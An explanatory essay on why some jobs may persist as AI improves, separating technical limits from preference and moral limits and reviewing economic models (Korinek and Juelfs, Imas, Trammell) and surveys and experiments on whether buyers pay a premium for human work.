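# Technical limits and demand for humans as reasons jobs may persist

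## Two reasons a job might survive AI, and how to tell them apart

People tend to give one of two reasons why some paid work will remain as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. Some say machines will keep failing at certain tasks. Others say people will keep wanting a human to do certain tasks, including some that machines do perfectly well. Writers often treat these as a single argument because they apply to much the same jobs, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. But they are separate claims, because improving a machine can remove its failures without changing what people want.

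In one shift, a hospice nurse may work out a morphine dose, write up notes, wash and turn a frail patient, explain to a daughter what the next two days will probably look like, and sit at the bedside for half an hour. Software can already do much of the arithmetic and paperwork. Washing and turning a frail person safely is still hard for robots, and that alone would be enough to keep a nurse on the ward. A machine can stay at the bedside for longer than a nurse with six other patients can, but even a better machine wouldn't satisfy a patient who wants a person there.

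Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, explains the difference in terms of outcome and process. The outcome of a task is what it achieves, such as pain relief or a filed tax return. The process is how the task is done, including who or what does it. A *technical limit* keeps a task with humans because no machine achieves the outcome well enough. A *preference limit* keeps it with humans because buyers want a human process even when a machine's outcome is as good or better. A *moral limit* keeps it with humans because people believe a human ought to do it, whatever the result. For example, a family might accept that a machine predicts the course of an illness better than any doctor and still think it wrong for a machine to decide when treatment stops.

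Susskind's three limits are comparative advantage, preference and morality. He leaves out technical limits because he asks what would remain if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people. His argument from comparative advantage is more about whether work exists than what it pays.

He gives three reasons why someone might prefer a human process. The first is aesthetic. A visitor to the Sistine Chapel is moved partly because a person painted the ceiling, and a similar reason applies to someone buying a hand-tailored suit. The second is achievement. People watch athletes, or chess players whom any good computer would beat, because they enjoy seeing a human do something that is hard for humans. The third is empathy, which matters when a person wants someone else to understand and share what they feel.

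Susskind warns that clients aren't necessarily paying for empathy just because it comes with a service. Accountants and financial advisers used to say that the personal touch protected their work. Then tax software and automated advice took over much of that work, because many clients had only wanted their tax return filed.

### Drawing a line around what machines can do

Economists long tried to predict which jobs would last by identifying the tasks machines cannot do. The most influential attempt, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, meaning those a person can accomplish by following explicit rules, and make workers more productive at non-routine ones such as problem-solving and complex communication. By this reasoning, somebody has to write down the rules for a task before it can be automated.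 People can't do that for much of what they know (a doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, soon has to appeal to "judgement"), so the tasks that depend on such knowledge stay with humans.

Machines soon took on several tasks that economists had thought were beyond them. Economists had put driving in this category, and a driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 the example was taking orders and waiting tables. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying, though a tablet can do only part of a waiter's job. In 2015 the example was identifying a bird from a glimpse, and an app could do it before the end of the year. In *Re-thinking the capabilities of machines in economics*, a working paper revised in 2018, Susskind argued that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks had repeatedly led economists to underestimate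 machines. He traced the mistake to the assumption that a machine needs the rules a human expert follows. A system can diagnose skin cancer without a dermatologist's rules by searching for patterns across many thousands of earlier photographs, a method no dermatologist uses.

Other economists saw social intelligence as the limit on automation. David Deming found that between 1980 and 2012 jobs and wages grew faster in occupations that demand social skill. In a 2017 estimate of which occupations computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne counted persuasion, negotiation and caring for others as bottlenecks. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) compares such scores with an index of how much each occupation depends on dealing with people. Frey and Osborne's risk score falls as the index rises (a correlation of −0.58) because they had assumed that social jobs were safe. Three newer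 measures of exposure to AI rise with the index (0.40 to 0.54), mostly because professional jobs involve a lot of both analysis and human contact.

### The EPOCH list

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management offer a current defence of human capabilities. *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* (2025) sets out what they see as AI's weak points, which are their starting point: learning from little data, extrapolating beyond the training data, problems with several defensible answers, relationships between people, and decisions that rest on personal belief. They then used interviews with experts to identify five groups of capabilities that let humans work where machines struggle, abbreviated as EPOCH. The right-hand column below classifies their reasons by the kind of limit each would be.

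| Capability group | Reason for thinking it stays human | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy and emotional intelligence | AI may detect an emotion, but people share it | Technical, preference, or both |
| Presence, networking, connectedness | Being there in person builds trust and helps ideas spread | Technical for touch and dexterity, preference for trust |
| Opinion, judgement, ethics | Nobody has settled who answers for an AI's decision | Mostly moral |
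| Creativity and imagination | Machines lack humour, improvisation and original ideas | Technical |
| Hope, vision, leadership | AI has no purpose of its own to pursue | Technical, or preference if followers want a human leader |

MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes how Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 750 clusters. They scored each cluster for EPOCH content, risk of automation and potential for augmentation (AI making the worker more productive), then compared the scores with changes in employment from 2016 to 2024. Occupations rich in any of the five capabilities grew, with hope showing the strongest association, while those with high automation or augmentation scores shrank. Loaiza and Rigobon call their regressions non-causal in *How Humans and AI Can Complement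 Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Most of the study period also came before ChatGPT, so the growth is weak evidence about what present-day AI can do. Nor can it show whether employers kept people because machines failed or because customers wanted people.

These sources mix technical limits with demand for humans throughout. MIT Sloan (2025), announcing the research, described capabilities that "AI cannot recreate" and, a line later, ones it "struggles to replicate", which is a limit AI could overcome. In the blog post's examples from finance, AI serves people shut out of banking poorly because there is little data about them, a technical limit that more data would ease. Loaiza and Rigobon go on to say that asking a chatbot isn't the same as asking a person. They explain this apparent preference by saying that machines lack the emotional ability to inspire trust, which is a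 claim about capability. The version of the list in Rigobon (2026), *The EPOCH of AI*, puts causal reasoning alongside integrity, and communication alongside genuineness and accountability.

Accountability is an especially poor fit for a list of machines' weaknesses, because even a system with flawless judgement could not be struck off a register or sent to prison. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of interview studies, one midwife asks whom people will sue when a machine does unexpected damage. Legislators and courts have to answer that question, however accurate the machines become.

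Creativity is the most clearly technical of the five claims, and it looks like the weakest. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) compared how exposed workplace tasks are to AI with what workers find meaningful in them. Tasks that require novelty and creativity were among the most exposed, while those that depend on empathy, relationships or being there in person were less exposed. Exposure isn't the same as replacement, but this difference is hard to reconcile with a list that treats creativity and empathy as equally safe.

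Wong tries to strengthen the case for technical limits by arguing that AI learns from records, while some skills, such as sensing that a pupil has just shut down, come from living through situations that leave no adequate record. In Wong's model, a task can require both this "first-personal" input and the kind of knowledge found in text. If neither can substitute for the other, output falls to zero as the first-personal input does, no matter how much computing power anyone adds. Wong assumes AI has none of this input, so the model implies that some tasks will always need humans.

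The argument depends on that zero. Susskind's objection to the old line applies here too, because a machine might use video, voice and past results to detect the pupil's withdrawal without ever having sat in a classroom. In Wong's experimental evidence, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get a task right when researchers had chosen it to lie beyond the model's reach. That result covers one model from 2023 and is weak evidence of a permanent boundary. Customer service representatives also rank as highly relational in Wong's index, yet the paper opens with an IKEA chatbot that resolved about 47 per cent of customer inquiries.

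### Cases that resist sorting

One of Wong's examples is the authority of a clinician who has accompanied many patients through bad news. That authority is partly skill and partly something patients grant to a person who has that experience, but might refuse to a machine that chose exactly the same words.

Empathy is ambiguous in the same way. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Susskind thinks machines already do well at the cognitive kind but have made no progress on the affective kind, and won't unless somebody builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people relate to machines, makes this missing feeling central to her case against using them in care. Susskind classes the demand for affective empathy as a preference, but on his account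 no machine can satisfy it, so there is a technical limit too. To separate the two reasons, we would have to imagine a machine that did feel and ask whether the patient would accept it. If the patient would still ask for a nurse, they wanted a human and not just the feeling.

Health workers also mix the two reasons. One midwife quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says AI can "functionally replace midwives, but never emotionally", which sounds like a claim purely about process. The midwife then immediately predicts more caesareans, which is a claim about outcomes that hospital records could disprove.

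A footrace requires human runners, so a robot that covers 100 metres in five seconds has done something different rather than run a better race. Many churches likewise hold that only an ordained person can perform certain sacraments, so for a believer a machine's version wouldn't be a sacrament. Better engineering can't change this, but a church can change its rules, and spectators can lose interest in athletics. Runners can earn a living only as long as people want footraces, so their job belongs with preference limits even though no machine could ever offer an equal product.

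Susskind admits that preferences and moral views can also be hard to tell apart. A useful sign of a moral view is that people mind what others choose. People who think a human should sentence defendants object to a machine judge in anyone's trial, even if the defendant asked for one, while people who just prefer a human barista don't care where their neighbours get coffee.

### The equal-quality test

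We can usually tell the two reasons apart by asking whether demand would change if a machine provided the service at the same quality and price. If buyers would be indifferent, a technical limit is protecting the job. If they would still choose the human, the service is a *human-premium good*, one worth more to buyers because a person provides it. (The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs write of "nostalgic jobs".) The premium is the price difference at which a buyer has no preference between the two. For example, someone who is indifferent between a human therapist at $90 and an equally good machine at $60 places a $30 premium on the human.

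Price has to stay fixed because the effect of cost can be mistaken for either kind of limit. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people, but households still hire cleaners because the robots are expensive. Quality is harder to hold fixed because buyers act on the quality they believe they will get. A patient who asks for a human doctor may just doubt the machine's ability. That counts as a technical limit, real or imagined, and a good track record could remove it. Researchers can show people identical work under different labels, or ask them to suppose that the machine is just as good, as a Harvard survey of occupations did, but neither method guarantees that people believe the quality is equal. The test also can't separate preference from morality by itself, because a buyer with either motive picks the human.

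The two reasons also have different implications as AI improves. Under a technical limit, human work disappears task by task, roughly when machines become good enough and cheap enough. A preference limit still protects jobs after that point, but how well it does so depends on how much buyers give up by choosing a person. Susskind doubts that many people would prefer a human no matter what they had to give up. Someone who picks a human doctor over an equally accurate machine may reconsider when the machine catches twice as many cancers. He suggests that tastes could even reverse, with audiences valuing music because no human could have written it.

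Moral limits depend on laws and professional rules, so they can preserve a job that customers would be happy to give to a machine. Susskind thinks how long these limits last depends on the moral view behind them. If that view gives any weight to results, a good enough machine's results will eventually outweigh the objection to using it. This argument doesn't apply if the view is based only on who acts, though he expects people who hold such a view to feel the strain as the results they are turning down get better.

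### What it means for jobs to persist

Even if a technical limit on AI holds, it may protect workers less than it seems to, because "jobs will persist" can mean that some paid human work exists, that wages stay above what a person needs to live on, or that labour keeps a large share of national income.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have some paid work, but not that it will pay well. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because each hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. In the same way, machines that are better at everything may still leave some tasks to people. But suppose a machine costs $1 an hour to run and in that hour can draft a hundred contracts or hold ten advice sessions, while a person can draft one contract or hold one session. The machine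 gives up ten contracts for each session it holds and the person gives up only one, so the person should give advice. But a buyer who doesn't mind which of them gives it can get a session from the machine for ten cents, so the person earns at most ten cents an hour.

A preference for humans can lift that ceiling, since the buyer no longer treats the machine as equivalent, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a salary. Volunteers already sit with dying patients in many hospices, and a patient who wants a person at the bedside isn't necessarily asking for a paid nurse.

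Wages can also hold up while labour's share of income collapses. For example, workers might receive 60 out of a national income of 100. If AI then raises national income to 1,000 and total pay doubles to 120, workers are twice as well off, but their share has dropped from 60 per cent to 12. Although no one has lost a job, ownership of the machines now matters far more.

These distinctions help explain how Susskind can be hopeful about particular occupations and gloomy about work in general. Camilla Cavendish, reviewing his *What Should My Children Do?* for the *Financial Times*, reports that he expects people to go on preferring human athletes and musicians, trusting human judges, and valuing human empathy in healthcare, psychotherapy, spiritual guidance and teaching. Yet in *A World Without Work*, a lecture of April 2026, he argues that demand for human work as a whole may end in "a withering".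 If patients will pay extra for a human therapist, some therapists will have paid work, but whether that work can support them and everyone who would become therapists once other jobs had gone depends on how much buyers spend on such services and how many people compete to provide them.

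## Economic theory: how far a preference for humans could support wages

Some people will probably always pay extra for a human singer or priest. Whether that keeps wages in general above the cost of living depends on how much they spend and how many workers compete for the money.

### When labour stops paying for itself

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, write an economy's output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the amount of labour and m is the amount of machinery. They choose units so that one unit of machinery costs one unit of output to use, and they use c₀ for the cost of keeping a worker alive. They then define three conditions.

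| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutability | Enough extra machines can replace any amount of labour | For all ℓ > 0 and m, there is a Δm such that F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m) |
| Strong redundancy | Those extra machines also cost less than the workers' subsistence | The same, with Δm < c₀ℓ |
| Weak redundancy | The market wage is below subsistence | F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀ |

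F_ℓ is the output that one more unit of labour adds, which in a competitive market equals the wage.

Perfect substitutability is purely an engineering condition. A machine that did a nurse's whole job for $10 million a year would satisfy it without threatening any nurse's job. Strong redundancy also depends on cost. If a worker needs $30 a day to live and a machine does the same work for $20, no employer gains by hiring the worker, even at a subsistence wage. Korinek and Juelfs point out that falling costs could close a very large gap. If the cost of replacing a unit of labour halves every two years, it drops from $1 billion to $1,000 in about 40 years.

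Weak redundancy can occur even if machines never learn to do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Labour is still essential, because nothing runs without that worker, but a second worker adds almost nothing. With everyone else competing for the same job, the wage falls below subsistence. A preference limit can fail to support wages for the same reason. A country that insists on human judges may need only a few thousand of them, which does little for the wages of millions of others.

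Comparative advantage doesn't solve this problem, because trade theory doesn't address whether workers earn enough to live on. But reducing the number of people who need work can help. A more generous welfare system would let some people stop looking for jobs, which might raise the wages of those still working above subsistence.

Korinek and Juelfs argue that no physical or economic law guarantees that humans are innately superior at certain things. Brain size limits human intelligence, and machine intelligence has been advancing much faster. They say machines wouldn't need consciousness or a soul to replace labour, only the ability to do every task with economic value, including those that take emotional intelligence. This is a good argument against a permanent technical limit. It is weaker if buyers pay for the feeling itself, as Susskind thinks some patients do, because consciousness would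 then be part of what has economic value.

In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs thought AI was nowhere near able to do all human work, and they listed planning and social intelligence among the things that still required people. They were judging the AI of the GPT-3 period, and their argument doesn't depend on that judgement.

### What nostalgic jobs would need

Korinek and Juelfs treat nostalgic jobs, the ones people want a human to do, as a possible exception to this. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Strong redundancy doesn't hold in such jobs, but they can keep wages above subsistence only if there are enough of them. Korinek and Juelfs think the survival of these jobs depends on three assumptions.

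The first assumption is that people can tell a human from a machine. A robot priest that understood the human psyche better than any human priest might pass for human, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people can distinguish human work from AI work, but buyers don't have to rely on their own senses. A church knows whom it has ordained, and a law could require sellers to disclose that a machine did the work. The assumption is weakest for things people buy at a distance, such as recorded music or written advice.

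People must also keep preferring humans when machines are better. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that they would, or should, if artificial judges were more accurate and more humane, or if self-driving cars killed far fewer people. Insisting on a human might then look brutish. This argument is much weaker for entertainment, because a pianist's wrong notes hurt nobody, while mistakes by a judge or driver can ruin lives.

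The third assumption is that humans have enough income to pay one another. This income needn't come from wages, since people can also pay for a haircut with dividends, rent or state benefits. But nothing in economics ensures that people will have enough of it. Korinek and Juelfs argue that, contrary to a popular idea, firms would not have to keep people in work to have customers, because machines could go on producing inputs for other machines.

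How far a preference for humans could support wages also depends on who has the income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make wealth ever more unequal. A few very rich owners could pay a great deal for each hour of human service, but their time for being taught, nursed or entertained would be as limited as anyone else's.

We can put rough numbers on the third assumption. Suppose machines have taken all other work, and everything people spend on human-premium goods goes to the workers who provide them. Then:

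average wage = share of spending on human-premium goods × total spending per worker

If total spending is $100,000 a year per worker, the average wage is $1,000 a year if 1 per cent of spending goes to human labour and $20,000 if 20 per cent does. If output then grows tenfold, even a 1 per cent share gives $10,000. That might be enough to live on, especially if automation has made food and clothing cheaper, though rent might not fall because land stays scarce. These figures are also averages, and a handful of stars could take most of the money.

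Wages can rise while the labour share falls in less extreme conditions too. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, further automation lowers it and raises wages.

### Imas's case for a large share

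It is harder to say whether people would spend something like 1 per cent or 20 per cent on one another's work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), expects a substantial share to go to this part of the economy, which he calls the relational sector. He argues that as AI makes commodities cheap, people will become richer in real terms and spend a larger part of their budgets on things whose value lies partly in the person providing them, such as teaching, therapy or a bespoke suit. In other words, these goods have an income elasticity above one.

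Imas uses farming as a precedent. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. People can eat only so much, so they spent the savings from cheaper food on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. He expects commodities in general to follow the same pattern. If the relational sector is also harder to automate, its relative prices will rise and it will take up still more of total spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

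Imas's main historical evidence is Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020), which estimates how far rising incomes, as opposed to changing prices, explain the movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. Imas reports that income effects account for over 75 per cent of this movement, a figure from a 2019 draft of the paper. In the 2020 version, the figure is over 73 per cent of the movement the model predicts within countries. The model explains 97 per cent of the variation in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, but 57 per cent for services. Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model of demand, found that incomes and prices mattered about equally.

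Even if the higher estimate is right, it doesn't quite support Imas's conclusion. Services include banking and haulage as well as nursing. Also, throughout those decades, people who wanted more medical care or schooling had to hire humans. We can infer that demand for care rises with income, but not that people would have chosen a person over an equally good machine.

The same goes for his figures on household spending. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. But restaurants also sell food and colleges also sell qualifications, and people might be happy to get these without the staff. Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive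 credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, which don't require a barista.

Imas has a further reason for thinking that demand for human work won't run out, which is that people care about status and exclusivity. Rank is relative, so no amount of general wealth satisfies everyone's desire for it. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group of others would be denied it. When machines make most goods abundant, those goods no longer set anyone apart, while another person's time remains scarce because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. But a beach house is exclusive too, and so is a machine-made watch in an edition of ten. For status to support wages, people must prefer to compete over human work in particular. (Imas's art experiment with Graelin Mandel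 tests part of this, by comparing what exclusivity adds to human-made and AI-made prints.)

Imas claims only that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy, and he is less confident about poor countries whose exports are commodities. He accepts that labour's share of national income may well fall, and that land, energy and computing power could absorb a lot of income.

### Trammell's model of scarce labour

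Most economic models of automation imply that labour's share of income will collapse. Trammell and Korinek reviewed several kinds of model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and concluded that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower the labour share. The economist Philip Trammell returned to the question in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He shows how a mild preference for what he calls human-intrinsic goods could overturn the usual result, then explains why he doesn't expect it to.

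His example has two goods, K provided by machines and L provided by people. A consumer's satisfaction, or utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine goods can provide at most 10 units of utility and human goods at most 1, so nobody in this economy needs human goods or is especially keen on them. But people get tired of machine goods as they pile up. One more unit of K adds 10e^−K to utility, which shrinks very quickly, while one more unit of L adds e^−L. In a competitive market prices are proportional to these amounts, so labour's share of spending is

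Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

If human work stays at L = 1, because the number of people doesn't grow, while machines multiply, the labour share rises from about 9 per cent at K = 1 to 52 per cent at K = 5 and 99 per cent at K = 10. By K = 5, consumers have more than 99 per cent of the utility that machine goods can ever give them. More of these goods would be worth almost nothing to them, so they bid against one another for concert tickets.

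Labour is also a luxury in this model. At the prices when K = 5, someone with less than about two-fifths of the average budget buys only machine goods, while someone with an enormous budget spends about five-sixths of it on human goods.

Standard models leave out this possibility partly because they treat consumption goods and new machines as the same kind of output. If making consumption goods requires people, so does making machines, and a shortage of labour slows the growth of machinery. Trammell separates the two by assuming that robots can build robots without human help, while consumers still want to hear a human sing. Machines then become abundant fast enough for the scarcity of people to matter.

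### Why Trammell doubts it

The model assumes that machine goods can never provide more than 10 units of utility, however many new ones people invent. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same assumption. The economist would have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and would spend the rest of their income on songs. A thousand years of growth later, people spend almost none of their income on songs, mainly because inventors created goods like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace.

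To include invention, he replaces the fixed ceiling of 10 with a ceiling N that can rise, so that machine goods provide utility of N(1 − e^(−K/N)). If N grows in step with K, keeping K/N at 1, the extra utility from another machine good stops falling. With L = 1, the labour share becomes 1/(1 + K), which is 9 per cent at K = 10 and 1 per cent at K = 100.

The result depends heavily on how fast the ceiling rises. At K = 100, labour's share is 99 per cent if N is 10, 35 per cent if N is 20, and 1 per cent if N is 100. Nobody can measure N, so we can't use the model to predict which of these to expect. Trammell relies instead on the long history of new products and on the likelihood that AI will speed up invention. He compares human work to original Coca-Cola, which had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. People still liked it, but companies kept inventing other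 drinks. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who wants company may accept a substitute less readily than someone who wants a drink.

Trammell also argues that human services take up the buyer's time. Suppose a viewer gets more utility from an hour of the best machine entertainment than from an hour with a human performer. The viewer then wouldn't go to the human show even if the ticket were free. Someone can prefer a human performance to an identical machine one and still never attend, because the machine performances on offer are far better. This is a serious problem for musicians and tour guides. It applies less to a nurse washing a patient, since the patient has to spend that time being washed anyway, and hardly at all to a hand-built table, although Trammell notes that furniture competes for room in the house.

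Other goods could also absorb the money. Land, natural beaches and patented inventions may stay as scarce as people do. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2 per cent of national income, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 per cent. Spending on weapons, lawsuits and advertising may keep growing because each side wants to outdo the other. Some people may never tire of funding good causes or research into longer life. Any of these could push labour's share of income towards zero if it came to dominate spending.

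Trammell agrees that the rich will at first compete for status by bidding for scarce human services. But people can also compete by owning sports teams or rocket companies, or by being richer than their rivals. Those who compete through investment accumulate more wealth than those who spend on entourages, so over time the investors' preferences count for more in the economy.

The best data on whether demand can offset automation come from Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018). For each good that American households buy, Hubmer calculated how much of the price ends up as pay, including pay at suppliers. This share is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for the purchases of households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. As incomes grow, spending therefore shifts towards goods that use more labour, as Imas says. Until the early 1980s, this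 shift roughly offset the replacement of workers by machines. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and the overall labour share dropped by about 5 percentage points between 1982 and 2007.

Both sides cite Hubmer, and his results support parts of both arguments. But they don't measure demand for humans as such, since a good can be labour-intensive only because nobody has automated it. They also don't show what will happen next. In *Latent changes in the labour share*, Goos and van't Klooster (2026) find that large shifts in American consumer demand between sectors have so far cancelled each other out, and infer that the labour share need not keep falling.

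### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Imas suggested in his essay that Trammell was asking about labour's share in the very long run, while his own question was where spending and jobs would go as commodities became cheap. Trammell objected in the comments that anyone interested in the future labour share has to include new products, and that the model behind Imas's essay left them out. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions. Both accept that AI will bring new products, but they disagree about whether these will outweigh the shift towards human services.

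They also disagreed about what we can learn from how today's rich spend. Imas had pointed out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food even though they could have anything a factory makes. Trammell answered that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human work ever since the Dark Ages, yet societies hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on human performers. On Trammell's view, you couldn't predict the budget of an American on $40,000 a year by studying a medieval lord. Imas replied that billionaires, unlike the lord, have automated alternatives and still pay for human work. This distinction is fair but doesn't fully answer Trammell, because the products that billionaires might prefer to human service may not exist yet.

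Imas considers performers a misleading example. His relational sector also includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, and he expects the human part of those jobs to matter more once machines take over the rest. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, spending on the human part may have risen considerably over time and could keep rising.

This broader category gives Imas much larger numbers, but it mixes jobs that persist because of technical limits with jobs that persist because people prefer a human. The sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, many of whom change dressings, mark homework or carry plates because no machine yet does it well or cheaply enough. If machines take over those tasks, the jobs that remain will depend on what people still want a human for. A patient might want a nurse's company for most of the day, or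 just ten minutes of conversation, in which case one nurse could look after many more patients and the hospital would need fewer nurses.

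## Surveys and experiments: do people prefer humans when AI is as good?

Researchers have studied which services people would still want from a human. Some asked people for their opinions, while others let them choose between a human and a machine or had them spend real money.

### Performance and principle

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. They wanted to separate objections that better AI would remove from those that would remain however good it became. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, giving 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. According to Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, participants said whether AI should fully automate an occupation's core tasks, first with its current capabilities and then supposing it outperformed humans at a much lower cost. An occupation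 counted as having public support if a majority of its raters favoured automating it.

The share of occupations with majority support rose from 30 per cent to 58 per cent in the imagined case. So in at least 28 per cent of occupations, only doubts about AI's performance or cost had prevented a majority.

Friis and Riley measured principled objections separately, using seven statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers on a 1-to-7 scale and classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12 per cent of occupations met this standard. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52) were also near the top,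 so the objection isn't limited to care work.

That leaves roughly 30 per cent of occupations in neither group, assuming that none of the repugnant ones had majority support. Most raters didn't want a superior machine to take these jobs over, but they didn't clearly think it would be wrong either. Some occupations may be in this middle group because of statistical noise. With 25 raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, so an occupation averaging 4.5 would count as ambivalent. People may also object to automating some parts of a job but not others. When Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI, one academic said they would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture.

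In Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, 94 to 96 per cent of respondents endorsed AI as a tool for human workers. People who insist on a human therapist may therefore accept software that lets each therapist see twice as many clients, which could reduce the number of jobs even in therapy.

Approving of something in a survey is also different from buying it. Friis and Riley's respondents gave up nothing by saying a job should stay human, and many were judging services they never buy. The statements on the moral scale are about what society should allow, so they come closer to measuring a moral limit than a preference limit. Someone could object to machine-made art and still buy it because it's cheap.

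### A market for human and AI designs

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a market in which people had to back their preferences with money. Across three studies, 1,025 Americans designed or bought simple computer games. The studies tested both reasons human work might persist, which are that humans have better taste than AI and that buyers will pay for human involvement even if humans don't have better taste.

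In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game like Tetris or Pong and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, trying out the game between rounds. For the competing games, a language model wrote one instruction to the same agent and could not test or revise the result. The agent wrote the code even for the "human-designed" games, while the person supplied the ideas and judged whether they worked.

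Buyers tried a game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it instead of the basic version. A computer then drew a random price. If the price was below a buyer's maximum, the buyer paid that price and played the game. Because the maximum affected only whether buyers got the game, not what they paid, they did best by stating what it was worth to them. Designers earned the amount their buyer had stated.

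On average, buyers would pay $0.47 for a game designed by AI and $0.37 for one designed by a person. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators. Their games earned better ratings than the amateurs' games, but a separate group of 549 buyers still valued them 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's, compared with 0.31 below for the amateurs' games in the first study. Buyers rated the AI games as more creative as well as more polished, which is further evidence that creativity is unlikely to be a lasting technical limit. The professionals had expected buyers to pay 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game.

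Only some buyers saw labels showing whether a person had designed each game. If buyers valued human involvement, the AI's lead should have been smaller among those who saw the labels. The lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8 per cent of the games.

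This is good evidence against a large premium for human game design, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With a p-value of 0.79, the data are compatible with a premium of up to about 6 or 7 cents, which would matter on a 37-cent game. Buyers also played for only about a minute and did not know the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about music and books, where a few stars dominate, and they acknowledge that buyers who knew a designer personally might behave differently.

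### Stories and art prints

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) found that readers can think less of AI writing without being less willing to pay for it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half knew AI had written it, and the rest believed it was by the author Jason Brown. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it more predictable and less authentic.

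Abel and Johnson then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. The two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label had made no significant difference to their offers either. One weakness of the design is that everyone was already halfway through the story, so even a reader who would never have started an AI story might have wanted to know how this one ended.

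Art buyers behaved differently in an experiment by Graelin Mandel and Imas, in which people bid for physical prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated work. If both kinds of print were worth $10 in a large edition, a human-made single copy would be worth $14.40 and an AI-generated one $12.10, a premium of $2.30 for human work. Imas attributes this to people thinking of AI work as reproducible, even when they are told that only one copy exists.

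As McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) point out in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, Mandel and Imas also found that a little AI involvement disproportionately reduced a work's value. Similarly, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found in 2023 that people were biased against AI-labelled art even when the AI had only helped a human artist. This might explain why Conlon and Schwardmann saw no human premium. Their labels told buyers that the human designers had worked with an AI, so anyone who cares about purely human work may have valued both kinds of game less. Selling hand-coded games in the same market would test this.

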